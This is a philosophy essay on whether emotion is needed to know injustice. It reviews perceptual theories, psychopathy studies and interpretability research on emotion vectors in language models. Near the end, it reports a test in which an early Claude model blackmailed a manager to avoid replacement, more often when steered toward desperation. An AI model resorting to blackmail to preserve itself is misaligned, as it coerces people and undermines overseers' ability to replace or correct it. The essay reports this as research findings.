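The onlooker could check her indignation if she had some other way to learn about injustice. According to the indispensability thesis, every other way ultimately depends on emotion. You can know that slavery was unjust without feeling anything, but only because you, or the people who taught you, once felt something about it or about similar wrongs.

Perceptual theorists do not have to accept this thesis, but they often do. Naar (2023), in *Emotions and the Action Analogy*, describes the usual picture, in which fear represents danger in a way no other state of mind can, just as sight does for blue. On this picture, a creature without emotions would be blind to part of the world. Naar explores comparing emotions to actions instead. An offensive remark can make it appropriate to answer back, but answering back is not how you find out that it was offensive.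 If anger is similar, people must learn about offences in some other way.

### The comparison with colour

The best argument for the thesis compares value with colour. Suppose a man tells a friend who has been blind from birth that his new car is red. She can tell other people its colour, but she may not fully grasp what he told her, because she has never experienced red. Likewise, someone who had never felt indignation could hear that slavery is unjust, and repeat it, without really understanding what injustice is. If that person lacked the concept of injustice altogether, they could not even believe that slavery is unjust, let alone know it.

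A blind woman can understand a good deal about red. She can know that scarlet is a shade of it and that nothing is red and green all over. With an instrument that measures reflected light, she could find out that a car is red without asking anyone, though she still wouldn't know what it is like to see red. Similarly, someone without emotions wouldn't know what it is like to be indignant, but she might still be able to find out which acts are unjust.

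A defender of the thesis can answer that the instrument detects red only because its makers knew which kinds of light look red to people who can see. This answer works for colour, because we group those kinds of light together only by how they look to us. For it to work for injustice too, unjust acts would have to have nothing in common apart from the feelings they deserve.

In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) argues that we need feeling to know a different group of values, such as the particular ways things are beautiful, charming, banal or horrific. He thinks you have to be moved by these values to know them, just as you have to see cherry red to judge much about it. He calls people who lack the right feelings "aspect-blind". He also points out that vague praise makes us doubt whether the speaker admires anyone, because a true admirer notices details that other people miss.

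Johnston also thinks that feeling has *authority*, meaning that it makes our desires and actions intelligible to us. If you had a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, but nothing about turning them appealed to you, you would wonder why you were doing it. By contrast, many experienced target shooters wince and miss when they first try to shoot an animal. Their revulsion makes sense to them, according to Johnston, because it reveals something bad about damaging the animal's body.

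It is unclear whether any of this applies to injustice. Johnston sets emotions aside because he thinks they typically arise after something has already attracted or repelled us. One of his examples also suggests that a belief about value can outlast the feeling. A lecturer teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time suddenly finds his words hollow. He still believes the course is good for his students and finishes the lecture out of duty. But he may have formed that belief when he still cared about the subject.

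Döring's example of a friend who works out from your hints that somebody's behaviour must be amusing raises the same problem about learning a value secondhand. Döring denies that "a purely intellectual pattern recognition" entitles the friend to call the behaviour amusing, and finds it plausible that being amusing is a matter of how things appear to us. If so, the friend has noticed features that usually amuse people but has not experienced the behaviour as amusing. A program that predicted perfectly when audiences would laugh would be in the same position.

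Döring allows that you can infer danger, as with the gorilla whose cage is open. Injustice seems to fall somewhere between amusement and danger. Suppose two pupils whisper in class, and the teacher punishes only one of them. You can infer that this is unfair without feeling anything, much as you can infer that the gorilla is dangerous. But you have to assume that people who do the same thing deserve the same treatment, just as you have to assume in the gorilla's case that being mauled is bad. A defender of the indispensability thesis can accept that you infer everything else and insist that these assumptions come from emotion. Anyone who rejects the thesis therefore has to explain where else they could come from.

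### Seeing that an act is wrong

One possible source of moral knowledge is perception. In an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, you come round a corner and find some young hoodlums pouring petrol on a cat and setting it alight. Harman writes that you can "see that it is wrong" without having to work anything out.

Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, argues that we can literally see that an act is wrong, though he agrees that wrongness has no shape or colour. In his view, you see it by seeing what makes the act wrong, much as you see that a man is angry by seeing his red face. Your experience of the scene also includes a sense that the act is wrong, which Audi says "may (but need not)" be emotional. You might feel revulsion when a man deliberately spills hot tea on his wife's hand because she embarrassed him. But you might have only a sense that something does not fit, for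 instance when a boy with a fever gets medicine and a girl with the same fever does not.

Audi's account makes emotion optional but still requires conscious experience, because he holds that every perception involves some appearance in consciousness. A system that had no conscious experience could not perceive wrongness in his sense.

Werner (2016), in *Moral Perception and the Contents of Experience*, gives emotion a larger role. He argues that people who lack emotional empathy experience some moral situations differently from most people, and that the best explanation is that badness appears in most people's experience but not in theirs. In an interview with the Prindle Institute, he called perceiving badness "a perceptual empathetic response". His interviewer pointed out that a lion tearing its prey apart also causes suffering, though we would not necessarily call that bad. We may perceive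 suffering through empathy whether a lion or a person causes it, but we also need to know who caused it and why before we can tell whether anyone did wrong.

Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, thinks we can explain Harman's case without saying that anyone literally sees wrongness. He compares Norma, who reacts to the burning cat as most people would, with Alex, who cannot feel empathy. Alex recognises the cat's distress from its behaviour, applies a moral norm he has learned, and works out that the act is bad. Norma reaches the same verdict immediately, and with revulsion. Väyrynen suggests that she also uses her moral beliefs to get from the facts to her verdict, but so habitually that she doesn't notice. Those beliefs have also helped shape her revulsion.

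A trained physicist may do something similar when she looks into a cloud chamber, where particles leave visible trails. It strikes her at once that a proton has gone by, but this doesn't mean she can see protons. Väyrynen adds that a photograph of a street child, or a description of someone pushing a man off a footbridge, can strike you as showing something bad just as the scene itself would. A single ability to move from facts to moral verdicts would explain all the moral cases, so we don't need to posit a separate ability to see wrongness.

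The way we check moral impressions supports him. To check whether two lines are equal, you look more closely or measure them. If you doubt that an act is wrong, you usually look for a consideration you missed or imagine the situation from someone else's point of view, much as you would check a piece of reasoning.

Audi accepts that background beliefs can influence what people perceive, but he denies that their moral judgments must be *based* on those beliefs. A child who sees a stabbing might have grounds for thinking the attacker is doing wrong before she has any general belief about stabbings. Audi also suggests that unequal treatment may disturb children before they have a concept of injustice, and may help them acquire that concept. Perception would then provide a starting point for moral thought. But a child who is disturbed seems to be having an emotion, so this example supports the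 indispensability thesis at least as well as it supports Audi's view.

A defender of moral perception can also point out that some moral impressions, like visual illusions, persist even when they conflict with a person's beliefs. A utilitarian might believe that burning the cat will do more good than harm and still be unable to stop experiencing it as wrong. Väyrynen replies that a habitual step in thought can be just as hard to suppress, especially when strong feelings accompany it, so persistence does not show whether Norma sees the wrongness or infers it.

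Alex matters more than Norma for the indispensability thesis. He reaches the right verdict without empathy, and if he knows that the act is bad, then people do not always need empathy to learn that something is wrong. But he relies on a learned norm, and the people who taught it to him may have needed emotion to discover it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* describes the philosopher Sarah McGrath's account, on which our perceptual system can justify our moral beliefs if it reliably tracks the moral facts, even if wrongness never appears in our experience. Training can help by making our senses better at picking up morally relevant signs, such as the whimper of a kicked dog. A system with a camera and a microphone could perhaps track the moral facts reliably too, provided that its training indicated which acts were wrong.

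The philosopher David Faraci raises a related difficulty for moral perception in general. You can see from Vera's scowl that she is angry only if you know that scowling is a sign of anger. Similarly, Faraci argues, you can see from a cat's suffering that someone is doing wrong only if you know how suffering is connected with wrongness. Audi replies that you need only be sensitive to the features that matter, without having any belief about the connection. This may be enough to justify a single verdict, but it doesn't explain how you became sensitive to the right features.

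### Intuition, principles and desire

Rationalists think that we can learn basic moral truths by understanding them. The philosopher John Bengson compares moral intuitions of this kind to more familiar experiences. *Perceptualism and the epistemology of normative reasons* illustrates his view with the experience of noticing that an argument is invalid. The flaw strikes you, more or less clearly, without your choosing to notice it, and you feel inclined to reject the argument. It might strike you in a similar way that punishing people for what they cannot help is unjust, even if you are calm.

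But intuitions about logic are easier to check. You can show that an argument is invalid by describing a situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. We have no comparable test for a basic moral principle, and a slave owner might have found it obvious that some people are born to serve. It is also hard to rule out that a moral intuition comes from emotion. Someone who finds the principle about punishment obvious has probably been indignant at unfair punishments since childhood, and her calm intuition may come from that experience. However, the mere possibility of this does not refute the rationalist.

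You can infer from the principle about punishment that it was unjust to punish the toddler for an accident. Döring objects that we first have to see a situation in a certain way to know which principles to apply. For example, Huck's treatment of Jim looks very different depending on whether we describe it as stealing property or as helping a human being gain his freedom. Döring adds that sympathy for Jim can lead a reader to judge that slavery is inhuman, even if this does not follow from any principle the reader already held.

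Sympathy is plausibly how many people improve their principles, but it may not be the only way. A reader who felt nothing for Jim could still notice that he makes plans and misses his family, as free men do. If she already thought it was wrong to sell a free man away from his children, she could ask what entitled anyone to sell Jim away from his. She would be relying on consistency, which can extend a sound principle to new cases only if she already has one.

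The philosopher Graham Oddie gives this role to desire rather than emotion. In his view, when you want something, it seems good to you, so desires can present value in something like the way perceptions present colours. The urge to turn doorknobs is a difficult case for this view, because turning them doesn't seem good in any way to the person with the urge. Oddie could exclude mere urges and count only desires in which something appeals to us. But these are close to the feelings Johnston describes, which Döring would classify as emotions. Desire also seems badly suited to revealing injustice. You may want the father to stop punishing his son because the punishment is unjust, or only because the crying annoys you.

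### People with reduced emotion

If every sound moral judgement required feeling, people with weak emotions should judge badly. In 2007, the neuroscientist Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain that helps connect emotion with decisions. People with such damage tend to feel less compassion, shame and guilt. The researchers compared the six people's answers to fifty short scenarios with those of twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve with no brain damage.

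The groups gave similar answers to most kinds of scenario, and all rejected serious harm for selfish reasons. But the six patients were more willing to harm one person to save several others. For example, they were more likely to approve of smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding and killing everyone in hiding. Philosophers disagree about such cases, and a utilitarian would say that the patients judged them better than the other groups did, so this difference does not show that the patients knew less about right and wrong.

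The patients' ordinary answers are also weak evidence against the indispensability thesis. The patients suffered the damage as adults, so they had grown up with normal emotions and could remember what they had learned, just as someone who goes blind at forty still knows that ripe tomatoes are red.

People who suffer such damage in infancy provide a better test. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old. Both showed little guilt about their bad behaviour and reasoned about moral dilemmas largely in terms of avoiding punishment. People who suffer similar damage as adults can usually still reason normally about such dilemmas. We would expect this difference if the indispensability thesis were true, but the study described only two people. The early damage may also have made it harder for them to learn from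 reward and punishment, which could explain their moral reasoning even if they had not lost access to value.

Psychopathy offers another test, because people with this personality disorder tend to lack guilt and empathy, often from an early age. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders to see whether they distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Young children usually do. They say that if the teacher allowed it, talking in class would be fine but hitting someone would still be wrong. The psychopathic group did not draw the distinction, and tended to say that breaches of convention would also be wrong if the rules allowed them. They were also less likely to mention harm to the victim. Blair suggested that they may have condemned everything to seem reformed.

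Eyal Aharoni and colleagues reduced this problem in a 2012 study of 109 offenders by telling them in advance how many of the listed acts were moral wrongs, so condemning everything no longer helped. The offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, although some components of psychopathy did, as did IQ. This study deserves more weight than Blair's because it was larger and its test was harder to fake. But an offender could do well on it by knowing which acts *other people* consider morally wrong, just as Döring's unamused friend can predict what others will find funny.

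A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues found only small relationships between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. Most of what people know about right and wrong seems to survive a serious lack of guilt and empathy. However, psychopathic people still have emotions, and they can get very angry when someone mistreats them. They have also spent their lives among people who feel guilt and empathy. No experiment has tested what a person without emotions could learn about injustice with no help from people who have them.

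### Where a system without emotion could begin

A system without emotion could most easily use inference. Given the principle about punishment and an accurate account of what happened at the ice cream stand, it could conclude that the toddler's punishment was unjust. It would also need to recognise that the accident was relevant and the colour of the ice cream was not. Neither task obviously requires feeling, but the system would still need a source for the principle.

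To have the kind of perception McGrath describes, a system would need correctly sorted examples or some other signal of which acts were wrong. If the signal came from people's reactions, the system's knowledge would be derivative, at least at first. Audi's and Werner's accounts would not help a system that felt nothing, because both require the perceiver to have an experience.

Desire is not an easier starting point for knowing moral value. A system could have goals, in that it acts to bring certain things about, but a goal might be like an urge to turn doorknobs, which does not present anything as good. A person without emotions might still learn from her own pain that suffering is bad, since pain is arguably a sensation rather than an emotion. A system that felt nothing could not learn it this way.

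This makes rational intuition the most promising way for such a system to get a first principle independently. If an intuition has to be an experience, the system can't use this method either. But perhaps understanding a principle can justify accepting it, whether or not it strikes one as true. The system would then need to understand what punishment and desert are, not merely be disposed to accept sentences about them, because training could just as easily dispose it to accept false principles.

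If understanding is not enough, the system would have to start from principles that people reached partly through feeling, but it could still learn things those people missed. For example, it might notice that a manager who condemns the father for punishing an accident also docks a waiter's pay for slipping on a wet floor.

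## Whether emotion-like states in an AI could perceive value

A language model that feels nothing may still have internal states that function in some ways like emotions. If a user proposes an exploitative scheme, for example, such a state might make the model more likely to object. These states are called *functional affect*, whether or not the system feels anything. If functional affect could present an act as unjust, an AI system could become aware of injustice somewhat as the onlooker does at the ice cream stand, without having to start from principles that people had reached through feeling.

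### How Anthropic found emotion vectors

The most detailed evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for emotion-like states inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models.

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and we can think of each list as a point in a space with a great many dimensions. An *emotion vector* is a direction in that space that corresponds to an emotion concept. The researchers found these vectors in four steps:

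1. They chose 171 emotion words, including "happy", "desperate", "guilty" and "indignant".
2. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels each emotion. It wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a student accused of plagiarism, which makes 205,200 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, thoughts and circumstances.
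3. They recorded the model's activity on each story and averaged it from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion *e*, they then subtracted the average for all the emotions from the average for that one: *v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*.
4. They removed confounds. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main patterns in how it varied, and took out of every vector enough of these patterns to account for half of the variation.

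The "indignant" vector is therefore roughly the difference between the model's activity on stories about indignation and its activity on emotional stories in general. The researchers could then measure how strongly the model's activity on a new text pointed in each vector's direction. They could also *steer* the model by adding a vector to its activity and seeing how its output changed.

In one test, a cheerful user says they took Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which is life-threatening. The model's early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses. In later layers, "terrified" activity was higher for the larger dose, and the gap was widest just before the model's reply. Since the user is equally cheerful in both versions, this activity did not just reflect the user's mood.

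To test the model's preferences, the researchers also wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked it to choose between them in every possible pairing and order. They used the 4,032 choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players get from their wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured its internal activity. "Blissful" activity correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and "hostile" activity at −0.74.

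Steering changed the preferences in the same directions. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another activity would win about 77% of them with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile".

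Sofroniew and colleagues describe the model as having "functional emotions" but do not claim that it feels anything. They also found no persistent emotional state belonging to the assistant, the character the model plays when it answers users. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text, and the same vectors serve for the user, the assistant and characters in stories. A classifier trained to find a lasting state identified a speaker's hidden emotion from fifteen options 76% of the time. On ordinary documents, however, it responded to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. The model may still be able to look up earlier emotional cues in a conversation when needed.

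### Comparing the vectors with perception

Tappolet compares human emotions with sense perception on seven points, and we can now do the same for emotion vectors. One point is that perceptions and emotions are both felt, but these experiments give no evidence about whether emotion vectors are felt.

The vectors do become active automatically, in that nobody has to ask about them. When a user mentioned an attached contract but had not attached it, activity in the "surprised" vector jumped as the model detected that the file was missing. But by "automatic" Tappolet also means that you can't simply decide to have an emotion. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that the same vectors are active when a user asks the model to play a sad character. An actor usually has to imagine something sad before he feels sad, whereas an instruction seems to be enough to activate the model's vectors.

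The evidence that the vectors are guided by the world is fairly good. In these tests the model's only information about the world came through text, but someone who gets angry at a newspaper report is also responding to the world through text. The dose test gives some evidence of analogue content, because activity on several vectors shifted as the stated dose rose from safe to dangerous. The model does not seem to have responded to the larger number alone, since the difference appeared only in layers where the model had combined the number with the words around it. But a graded response is not enough for perception, since even a thermometer has one.

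It is harder to say whether the vectors are isolated from inference. The model has to combine the dose with what it has learned about the drug, but seeing depth also takes a lot of processing. In some other cases, a vector was active while the model wrote out its reasons, so the activity may have resulted from the reasoning.

There is even less evidence for informational encapsulation. In the early layers, the model's activity was much the same whether a user reported feeling an emotion or *not* feeling it. By the late layers, the word "not" had reduced the activity almost to zero. Information from the rest of the sentence corrected the early response, whereas the Müller-Lyer illusion persists even when people know the lines are equal. However, this result only shows how the model understands a sentence, and researchers have yet to publish a direct test of recalcitrance.

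The most important question is whether the vectors can be correct or incorrect in the same way as perceptions of value. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and "terrified" activity rises with a dangerous dose. But on Sofroniew and colleagues' interpretation, the vectors track whichever emotion concept helps the model predict the coming text, which is a different standard of correctness. In a story about Fiona, who is afraid of a harmless frog, "terrified" activity would help the model predict that she will back away. It would correctly represent Fiona's fear, but it would be incorrect as a perception of danger.

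We can't tell from the dose test which of these standards applies, because the model was about to write a worried reply. In similar conversations, emotional activity just before the reply predicted its tone, with a correlation of 0.87. So the "terrified" activity carries information about danger, as a gauge might, but it may represent only the worry the assistant is about to express.

According to *Functional Emotion Without Character*, an emotion representation has no direct equivalent of accuracy, because there is no fact for it to be right about. The closest equivalent is whether the state is appropriate to the situation, which is a normative question. Tappolet would disagree in the case of human fear, which she thinks can be accurate about value. If she is right, an AI's states could in principle be accurate too, but we would first need evidence that they represent value at all.

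### Why preferences are not evidence of value

The preference test does not provide that evidence, because the researchers compared the vectors with the model's own choices, not with what is good or bad. Fraud against the elderly came near the bottom of the list, where a decent person would put it, but the correlation could be just as strong in a model that preferred fraud and whose "blissful" activity rose in response to it.

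Sofroniew and colleagues ran the same comparison on the model before it was trained as an assistant. Its preferences were largely similar, but training made misaligned and unsafe activities less attractive to it. The steering results are also a reason for caution. The "blissful" vector made activities more attractive although nothing about them had changed, much as the drug in Carter's example would distort someone's admiration for a stranger.

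The study's closest example of indignation involves a user who asks for mobile game features that will keep young, lower-income players spending money on chance-based rewards. The "angry" vector was highly active while the model reasoned that this would exploit vulnerable people, and became less active once the model had refused and offered other help. This looks like anger at a wrong done to strangers. However, the researchers found the example by ranking transcripts from over 6,000 test scenarios by how active each vector was and reading the top fifty for each. This is a good way to find striking cases, but it does not show how often the "angry" vector is active when a request is innocent or inactive when a request is immoral. We would need both rates to know whether the vector detects wrongdoing.

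### Emotion vectors in other models

Researchers have found similar vectors in other models. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the first parts of the study with newly generated stories on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without assistant training. In both models, the vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. This dimension's correlation with people's ratings of pleasantness was 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. A second dimension, intensity, matched people's ratings only in the late layers and with the full list of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

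Much of this structure was already present in Gemma's word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that stand for words before the model processes any context. The correlation with pleasantness in the embeddings was 0.48. Embeddings reflect how people generally use words like "grief" and "joy", and contain nothing about what is happening in a particular story. The human-like arrangement of the vectors is therefore poor evidence that a model perceives anything. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the arrangement surprising.

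*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering also changed behaviour in small models, at every size tested from 124 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A model with 124 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and it would be very surprising if it perceived value. So a vector can't count as a perception just because it changes behaviour.

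Some of these effects may also have little to do with emotion in particular. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models that were sorting tweets into positive and negative. As a control, they removed random directions, matching the size of the disturbance to the network. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in each model and was not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not shown the mechanism to be uniquely emotional.

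*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looked for a single direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. Steering the model along this direction controlled which of two tasks it chose, while steering equally strongly along a random direction had no effect. The steering worked about equally well when one task was harmful and the other benign, so this is another state that can move a model towards the worse option. Williams adds that removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and that steering had no effect in a larger model.

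### Emotion concepts and emotions

Goldenberg and Gross argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers found representations of emotion concepts, not emotions. In their view, emotions interpret situations and also reorganise how a creature processes information. When you are afraid, your attention narrows, you decide faster and you remember threatening things better, and these changes last as long as the fear does. Claude's network performs the same sequence of calculations for each token whether or not its "afraid" vector is active. Goldenberg and Gross think the vector affects the output only as any other feature of the context would.

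They are also suspicious of how consistent the vectors are. Brain imaging studies have mostly failed to find a distinct pattern for each emotion, and fear looks different in different people and situations. A single, stable "afraid" vector therefore seems to them more like knowledge of what the word means than like fear itself. This point is less persuasive, because if fear represents danger, we might expect something in it to stay the same across cases, even if brain scanners can't detect it.

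The claim about reorganised processing is stronger, but Goldenberg and Gross base it mainly on how the network is built. Williams notes that none of the main studies tested whether these states bias a model's attention, memory or judgement of ambiguous cases, as moods do in people and animals. A model that writes out its reasoning can also change how it works over many steps, even if each step has the same structure. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards desperation in one scenario, its reasoning became frantic and jumped between options. This falls short of the sustained changes across several systems that Goldenberg and Gross require, but they may be wrong to rule such changes out.

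It is also not obvious that perceiving value requires the changes that come with an emotion, such as reorganised processing. Yip asks whether emotions give us access to properties, let us act on them and justify our beliefs, and a system might do all three calmly. Reorganised processing matters more if Brady is right that emotions are useful because they hold our attention and make us look for reasons. A vector that made an angry sentence more likely but did not make the model examine the case more closely would not be useful in this way.

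Williams's worry is more damaging to the comparison with indignation. An emotion belongs to someone, so being upset is different from thinking that a friend is upset or playing an upset character. Since the vectors are the same for every speaker, they may be more like beliefs about who feels what. If a story describes a father who enjoys humiliating his son, "happy" activity might be high because the father is happy, which would give the model no information about whether the humiliation was wrong.

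*Functional Emotion Without Character* similarly asks for evidence that an emotion-like state is the system's own. The state would need to track the system's own history and circumstances, and what the system has learned about human emotions would need to fall short of fully explaining it. The second condition matters because a model trained on human writing will learn how fear, anger and shame are related, just as it learns how countries and capitals are related.

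The best candidate so far for an emotion-like state that could perceive value comes from an experiment by Han and colleagues, which Williams describes. They trained a small model to move through a maze in which one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. They found internal activity that distinguished good endings from bad ones, and the same activity appeared when the model had got a maths question right or wrong. This activity seems to track how well the model is doing at its task, although in the maths test the researchers had just told it whether it was right. Williams doubts that this is pleasure or displeasure, since a cool-headed chess player can keep track of who is winning without feeling much. Nor would tracking success be enough to perceive moral value, because someone can succeed at a task while acting wrongly, as a fraudster does when his scheme works.

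### What an AI could be concerned about

Döring and Roberts hold that emotions show value in light of what someone cares about. If they are right, we would have to know what an AI cares about to know what its emotions could reveal.

An AI might be concerned with whatever goal it is pursuing. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, the assistant learns from company emails that another system is about to replace it, and that the manager in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" reduced it to zero. If the desperation reveals anything here, it reveals that the assistant could use the affair to save itself, not that doing so would be wrong.

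Reducing "nervous" activity also led to more blackmail, and the model expressed few moral reservations. This result is the study's best hint that an emotion-like state can help a model take moral considerations into account. But the reduction may just have made the model write like a confident schemer.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* looks for an AI system's concerns in what it needs to keep running. A robot stops when its battery is empty, whereas a model can ignore a sentence about a low battery. The paper suggests giving an AI agent a limited number of actions or a limited amount of computing time, then comparing what happens when this really runs out with what happens when a text only describes it as running out. This test would help to interpret another observation by Sofroniew and colleagues, that "desperate" activity rose during a long programming session when the model noted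 that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget. The assistant really was running short of tokens, but the model may have been responding only to the words saying so.

A concern for its own battery would not make a system indignant, however. It might make the system aware of dangers to itself, but not to a toddler. According to Deonna and Teroni, you have to care about justice to feel indignant. A model's reluctance to help with fraud could be the beginning of such a concern if it were stable enough. But Williams reports that preferences like these change when a model takes on a different character. An actor who plays a villain normally still cares about justice. If a model's dislike of fraud disappears as soon as it plays a villain, the concern belonged at most to the assistant character. Some philosophers would say that such a character is the only thing in an AI that could have concerns.

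### What each version of the theory requires

In Tappolet's theory, an emotion is a perceptual experience, so if an AI system felt nothing, none of its states would be emotions, however reliably they responded to injustice. If it did feel something, the feeling would also have to represent an act as unjust without using the concept of injustice. Someone could drop the requirement of feeling but keep her later comparison of emotions with the mind's representations of distance and number, since a system can presumably represent a distance without feeling anything. That would be a different theory, but researchers could test it on an AI.

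Döring also treats feeling as part of the evaluation, and adds that an emotion must reflect the subject's concerns and make sense of what the subject does. If an AI system refuses a request, for example, it would have to refuse because the request seems unjust to it. It is not enough that a vector causes the refusal.

A reliabilist version could require only that the moral beliefs these states produce are mostly true in the settings where people use the system, whether or not the system feels anything. None of the studies above measured how often such beliefs are true, so they neither support nor refute it.

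### An experiment on value detection

To find out whether a vector detects injustice, researchers would have to separate injustice from people's feelings about it. They could make the "indignant" vector from stories, as before, and measure its activity on new moral cases grouped in sets of four.

| | Someone in the story is indignant | Nobody in the story is indignant |
|---|---|---|
| **The punishment is unjust** | A father harshly punishes a toddler for dropping an ice cream by accident, and an onlooker protests | The father does the same, and the onlookers go on eating |
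| **The punishment is fair** | A father takes away a ten-year-old's ice cream because he threw it at his sister, and the boy protests | The father does the same, and the boy shrugs |

A vector that detects injustice should be more active in stories where the punishment is unjust, whether or not any character is indignant. If it only represents characters' indignation, it should be more active whenever a character is indignant, even if the punishment is just. The most informative story is the one where nobody minds an unjust punishment, because the model cannot infer the injustice from anyone's reaction. The researchers should measure the vector's activity before asking the model for a verdict, so that they do not just record the tone of the answer it is about to give.

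They should also change details that don't matter, such as the family's names, nationality or clothes, and see whether the activity stays the same. One study gives reason to doubt that it will. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to short moral cases and asked seven models to rate how acceptable the behaviour was from 1 to 7. In the most sensitive model, positive emotions raised the ratings by 1.21 points on average and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. The larger models shifted less, and people did not show this pattern.

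Some of Saim and Jiang's cases came in groups that differed by only a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Adding an emotion made models rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in up to 20% of these groups. But an emotion can be relevant to the judgement. Remorse made behaviour seem *more* acceptable, perhaps because we think better of people who regret what they do. Saim and Jiang recorded only ratings, so we do not know whether anything like functional affect caused the shifts. Groups like these would suit the proposed experiment well.

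The last stage would be to intervene on the vector. If the model uses "indignant" activity to recognise injustice, removing it should make the model worse at telling unjust acts from innocent ones. It should do more damage than removing a random direction of matched size, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would have to distinguish this from a model that has only become more lenient. They could use a standard measure,

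*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of unjust acts that the model condemns, *F* is the share of innocent acts that it condemns, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose the model at first condemns 80% of the unjust acts and 20% of the innocent ones, so *d*′ is about 1.7. If it condemns 60% and 8% after the researchers remove the vector, *d*′ is still about 1.7. The model has become more lenient but is just as good at telling the acts apart. If it condemns half of each, *d*′ is zero, and the vector was probably carrying information that the model needed.

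The order of processing inside the network would matter too. If researchers could detect from an early layer that the model represents an act as unjust, but found "indignant" activity only in later layers, that activity would look like a response to an injustice the model had already registered. This is how Müller understands indignation in people. If removing the vector also left the model's verdicts as accurate as before, the model would be recognising injustice without its functional affect.

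A positive result would have limits, because the researchers would need people to judge which punishments were unjust. If they started with cases on which people with very different moral views agree, the result would show only that the vector matches human opinion on easy cases. The evidence would be stronger if the vector responded to an injustice that most people had overlooked but came to recognize when they looked at the case again.

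## Educating human feeling and training an AI to detect value

If researchers did find a state in an AI that responds to injustice, the system would have acquired that response in training. People have to acquire theirs too. Newborns don't feel indignation at a harsh punishment, and philosophers since Aristotle have tried to explain how children come to feel it.

### How people learn what to feel

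Aristotle thought that we become just by doing just things, as we learn the lyre by playing it. A small child shares her cake at first because her parents make her, and in time she does it willingly. Philosophers call this *habituation*, and it is meant to change what she enjoys as well as what she does. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that someone who abstains from bodily pleasures and enjoys abstaining is temperate, whereas someone who resents it is intemperate. In Book 10, he describes pleasure and pain as "the rudders" by which we steer the young.

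A child who gets praise whenever she shares may learn only to like praise. *Aristotle on Learning to be Good* (Burnyeat, 1980) argues that she may believe her parents when they tell her that sharing is just, but she has not learned it for herself until she values sharing for its own sake and so takes pleasure in it. Habituation of this kind would develop what Carter calls generative emotional skill.

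Ronald de Sousa, whose 1987 book began the present debate, gives a more detailed account of how particular emotions get their objects. He thinks we learn each emotion from *paradigm scenarios*, first from daily life in early childhood and later from stories and art. A scenario combines a typical situation with the responses people around the child treat as normal. Suppose a boy screams when his sister snatches his toy. His mother tells him he is angry because his sister took it, and makes her give it back. He learns that anger goes with having something taken from him and that it calls for putting things right. Later he may get angry when a colleague takes credit for his work, because the situation resembles the one he learned from.

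This would explain why an emotion can be quick and how it can go wrong. If a father's childhood scenarios for anger were all about disobedience, a dropped ice cream may look like disobedience to him. De Sousa allows that we can revise an emotion by applying a different scenario. The father might see the accident differently if he remembered a teacher who once punished him for something he couldn't help. But he would still have to decide which scenario fits better, and both come from his own past.

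In his 1757 essay on taste, David Hume says that the standard of taste is the shared verdict of good critics, who have good sense and delicate feeling, have practised and made comparisons, and are free from prejudice. He illustrates delicate feeling with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

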